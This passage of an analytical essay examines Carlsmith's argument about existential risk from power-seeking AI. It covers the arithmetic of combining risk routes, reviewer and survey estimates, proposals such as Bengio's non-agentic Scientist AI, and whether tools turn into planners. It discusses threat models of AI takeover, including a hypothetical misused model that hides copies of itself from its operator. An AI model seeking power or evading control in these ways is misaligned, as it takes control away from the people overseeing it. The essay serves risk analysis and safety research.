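1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.04) = 8.9%.

The table shows how the risk argument changes under different assumptions. Ben Garfinkel gave premise 3 a probability of 15%, partly because he thought it might be easy to train systems not to seek power.

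| Assumption | Power-seeking route | Other routes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's six probabilities | 5.1% | 4% | 8.9% |
| Premise 3 halved, to 20% | 2.6% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Premise 3 at Garfinkel's 15% | 1.9% | 4% | 5.8% |
| No power-seeking route | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Other routes halved | 5.1% | 2% | 7.0% |

In this example, halving the probability of premise 3 reduces the total risk from AI by just over a quarter, whereas an estimate that counts only power-seeking would fall by half. Even proof that no AI system will ever seek power would leave almost half of the total risk.

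### When the routes affect each other

The routes are almost certainly not independent, but if the 5.1% and the 4% stay fixed, dependence can't change the total very much. The total ranges from 5.1%, if the other routes lead to catastrophe only in futures where power-seeking does too, to 9.1%, if the two never coincide. Dependence matters far more to people who think the risks are high, since two routes with a 50% chance each could give a total anywhere from 50% to 100%.

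Power-seeking and the other routes to catastrophe can share a cause, which makes them more likely to happen together. Suppose all the risk lies in one possible future in ten, in which companies race each other and governments ignore warnings. In that future, power-seeking has a 51% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other routes have a 40% chance. The chance that at least one of them does is 71%, so the overall risk is 7.1%, instead of the 8.9% it would be if the two risks were independent. Preventing the race would remove both risks. Evidence that one risk is high would also suggest that the other is, because a government that ignored an AI-designed pathogen would probably ignore a power-seeking program too.

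Many AI systems could also fail for a single reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and argued in the Open Philanthropy questionnaire that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, as competing companies and countries do. He found it implausible that so many different systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith replied that they share an obvious cause of failure. If nobody has worked out how to build APS systems that don't seek unintended power, everyone's APS systems will be dangerous. The systems wouldn't need to cooperate. He imagines several powerful systems that each maximise clicks on a different website and hold each other in check, while people can no longer compete with any of them.

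One catastrophe can also prevent another. If a war destroys civilisation in 2040, no AI will take over in 2060. An estimate of the probability of a takeover should allow for this, but an estimate that assumes nothing else goes wrong first should not. Adding the two kinds of estimate together is a mistake, though a small one when the probabilities are small. Smaller disasters can have the same effect. A war that destroyed the main chip factories would delay powerful AI, and a terrorist attack that used AI might frighten governments into controlling it properly.

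Misuse can also lead to misaligned power-seeking. An anonymous reviewer complained that Carlsmith had neglected this connection. For example, a criminal might download a model, strip out its safety training and tell it to steal money. If the model then starts to hide copies of itself from the criminal, the case belongs under both misuse and misalignment, and anyone who adds up the risk from each route must count it only once.

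Some people might release a power-seeking system on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they might underestimate the danger, accept it for profit, or want AI to replace humanity. Such a system has all three APS properties, but it falls outside Carlsmith's premises if its builder intended the takeover.

### What the reviewers thought

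Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Their estimates ranged from David Thorstad's 0.00002% to above 77% from Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle two were 2% and 3.5%. The table shows Carlsmith's figures and those of the ten reviewers who gave separate probabilities for the premises about the difficulty of alignment (3) and permanent disempowerment (5).

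| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| *Joe Carlsmith* | 40% | 40% | 5% |
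| Neel Nanda, machine-learning researcher | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 75% | 95% | 65% |

Much of the reviewers' disagreement is about whether planners will seek power and whether people can stop them. The reviewers were estimating only the power-seeking route, so their estimates would hardly reflect any disagreement about the missing routes. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the individual steps multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He worried that splitting a prediction into many steps makes the outcome look less likely than it is.

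Lifland also estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at about 35 to 40%, compared with 30% for the six premises. On his figures, the six premises cover 75% to 86% of the risk. The remaining 14% to 25% includes power-seeking cases that break one of the premises, so routes without any power-seeking account for less than that.

A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, later assessed the same premises and reached an overall estimate of 1%. They were much more optimistic than Carlsmith about the last three premises. He read their reasons but did not move far towards their view.

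### Estimates for separate routes

Researchers often estimate the total risk from AI but seldom break it down. Even the totals are hard to compare. Some people who quote a "p(doom)" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains.

The best attempt to divide up the risk is now old. Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance from August 2020. The researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave the probability of each of five explanations:

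- A single hostile superintelligence took over the world.
- Many AI systems had accidentally learned to seek influence.
- AI pursued goals that are easy to measure, and people lost influence over the future.
- AI made a war between people possible or much worse.
- Someone deliberately misused AI.

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Only the first two scenarios clearly match Carlsmith's argument. The median respondent gave the first three a combined 50%, so even AI safety specialists placed about half of the danger outside the best-known scenarios of misaligned AI.

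Their confidence in this was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (complete certainty). Every explanation had at least one supporter who thought it at least 70% likely. Most of the "other scenarios" they described had never been described publicly before.

These proportions offer a rough check on the illustrative 4%. If misaligned power-seeking made up half of the total risk, Carlsmith's 5.1% would imply about five more percentage points from everything else. Lifland's proportions would imply only one or two. Applying one person's proportions to another's estimate is crude, but 4% is at least not an extreme guess.

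Newer surveys give more detail about harms short of existential catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts estimated that, without further precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. Weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power and false information were also among the five most severe risks.

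The experts' answers support taking many routes seriously, but less strongly than they may seem to, because Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, a threshold Hurricane Katrina would have met. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but with this much overlap, the experts' answers don't imply such a precise figure.

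In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people at a February 2026 meeting of leaders in existential-risk work gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The question was not limited to AI, and nobody asked them to split the figure by cause. When asked about resources, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while the average response leaned slightly towards less work on misaligned AI takeover. This may only mean that they considered human takeover more neglected. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that argued for this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably already made up their minds.

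In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a similar question. Their median answer was 10%, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the main cause. Almost none named malicious use. But each model had to pick a single cause, so if they all rated loss of control even slightly more likely than misuse, they would all have picked it. Kauk also thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written. Their answers varied far less than people's do. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5% and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

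None of these surveys gives a current probability of existential catastrophe for each route, so anyone who needs those probabilities has to judge the routes directly.

### Ways to restructure the argument

The simplest change would be to keep Carlsmith's argument narrow and label it more clearly. Each premise makes a fairly definite claim, so people who disagree can see which premises they disagree about, as the table shows for Thorstad and Kokotajlo. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defended splitting a claim into parts because people who don't may overlook how many things have to go wrong. His report also has a version with only three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%.

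Readers may mistake a narrow argument about AI risk for the whole subject. One expert questioned for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that the danger comes from rogue AI and not from slow damage to society. Clearer labels on risk figures would help, but people tend to drop the labels when they quote the figures.

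Researchers could instead list every route and estimate each one. The online tool described in *We made a map of the doom debate* works this way, and shows users which of their assumptions most affect their total. A list makes it obvious that closing one route is not enough. Soares and Lifland both thought that Carlsmith's structure hides this. Lifland suspected that readers picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed, when they should ask about the chance that no developer will ever release one that does.

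However, listing routes separately can bias the total estimate upward. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people gave a higher total for deaths from natural causes when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Similarly, dividing AI risk into 20 routes will probably produce a higher total than dividing it into three. A long list also takes far more work, because each route needs its own chain of premises, and it can still omit a route that nobody has thought of.

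A decision tree avoids double counting because its branches can't overlap, but it may leave out a lot. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a second path to doom, in which AI takes over without being misaligned. But its tree still assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, which excludes misuse, accidental war and most of the other routes.

A third approach starts from capability alone, without requiring planning or strategic awareness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a similar approach, treating AI takeover as one of several "grand challenges" that rapid progress in AI would bring. The approach covers both the paperclip owner's obedient tool and Bostrom's paperclip AI. Governments can also test for capability more easily than for motives.

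A risk argument based on capability doesn't explain why people would fail to correct the harm, whereas explaining this is the strength of Carlsmith's argument. An AI that designs excellent drugs might be as capable as one that resists shutdown. An argument based on capability also misses programs that are not capable at all, such as those that sold shares in the Flash Crash.

It seems best to keep Carlsmith's six premises unchanged as one branch of a larger argument. The other branches could each cover a different obstacle to correcting the harm, such as an owner who protects the system, a failure too fast to stop, or dependence too great to reverse. Some cases would still fit two branches, but fewer than if the branches were kinds of technology, and each would need an explanation of why the harm becomes permanent.

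### AI without agency

If APS systems were the whole problem, developers could solve it by building capable AI that doesn't plan or pursue goals. The best-developed proposal for such AI is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

Scientist AI would have a world model that produces theories to explain the available data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The developers would train it to explain what people do and write, instead of imitating or pleasing them. To stop it from influencing events, they could have it predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. An election forecast can affect the vote, but a system trained to predict the result as if nobody had forecast it would gain nothing from affecting the vote.

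Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help scientists, to research safer ways of building more capable AI, and to act as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

If the design works, Carlsmith's argument doesn't apply to it, because a system with no goals has no reason to seek power. The design would also remove much of the incentive to flatter users or deceive a grader. The hard part is ensuring that no goals emerge in training. Carlsmith warned that a powerful text predictor might start to plan internally just because planning improves its predictions. The proposal includes several measures against this, such as training that doesn't depend on the system's real-world effects, but in 2025 it was still a research plan.

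Most of the other routes stay at least partly open:

- **Misuse.** Someone who plans a coup could ask which officers are likely to refuse orders and get an excellent answer. The system could check its own answers for harm, but whoever runs it decides how strict the check is.
- **Interactions.** A guardrail that examined each of the 150 trading programs separately would find little wrong with any of them. It would help only if someone asked what all 150 would do together.
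- **Slow loss of influence.** Companies would need fewer experts if a machine gave better answers, whether or not the machine had goals.
- **Repeated errors.** Honest probabilities would make people less likely to trust a false alarm. But if every company used the same guardrail, one blind spot could let the same harmful action through everywhere.

With the illustrative figures, the risk would be 4% instead of 8.9% if every developer switched to safe non-agents. If the better tools also made the other routes 50% more likely, the risk would be 6%. That would still be a large improvement, but it requires nearly every developer to switch. If only half switched, the power-seeking risk might fall by much less than half, because premise 4 requires only some deployed systems to seek power.

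### Whether tools stay tools

Developers may not be willing to stop at tools. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planners: they are useful, they may be the cheapest way to automate many jobs, and planning may develop whether or not anyone wants it. He puts the most weight on usefulness and quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about which route to drive. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to planners, but expects the pressure for it to continue.

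Carlsmith is also wary of his own reasoning here. People have often claimed that to do a task, a machine would need the same ability that humans use for it, and he thinks such claims have a poor record. He would find it very comforting if planners turned out to have no special advantage.

In the Open Philanthropy questionnaire, Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith's 80% probability for the premise about incentives. He thought that AI that only answers questions would probably make human workers more productive without replacing them. If explosive economic growth required AI that could replace them, the incentive to build planners would be enormous. But he expected planners to arrive much later than other very capable AI. By then, people would have years of experience and many powerful tools they could use to defend computer networks, fight any system that misbehaved and work out how to align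 the planners.

Carlsmith doubted that tools would be enough. He thought planners would probably be better than tools at science, strategy, persuasion and other work that brings power, so people with only tools would gradually fall behind. He saw tools as a temporary fix, if they worked at all. He wrote that question-answering systems would help a lot, but only if they were honest, didn't develop long-term goals, and led to safety methods that worked for everyone able to build a planner.

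Developments since then have mostly supported Carlsmith's view. The long period of powerful tools without planners has not happened for language models. Companies now sell the same models as chatbots and as agents, and the best hacking tools already plan their own attacks. Aschenbrenner was right that tools would help with defence, since companies use AI to find and fix software flaws. But the models that do this are often planners too.

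Translation programs and protein predictors still just return an answer, because that is all their users want from them. Where customers want a finished job, it is easy to turn a good adviser into an agent. A short program can ask the adviser which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. The adviser still has no goals of its own, but the combination makes and executes plans, so it is an agentic planner by Carlsmith's definition, like his automated chief executive. Bengio and colleagues design their system to avoid feedback loops of this kind. A company that kept the system on its own servers could try to block customers from building such a loop, but it couldn't do much about a stolen copy or a rival's imitation.
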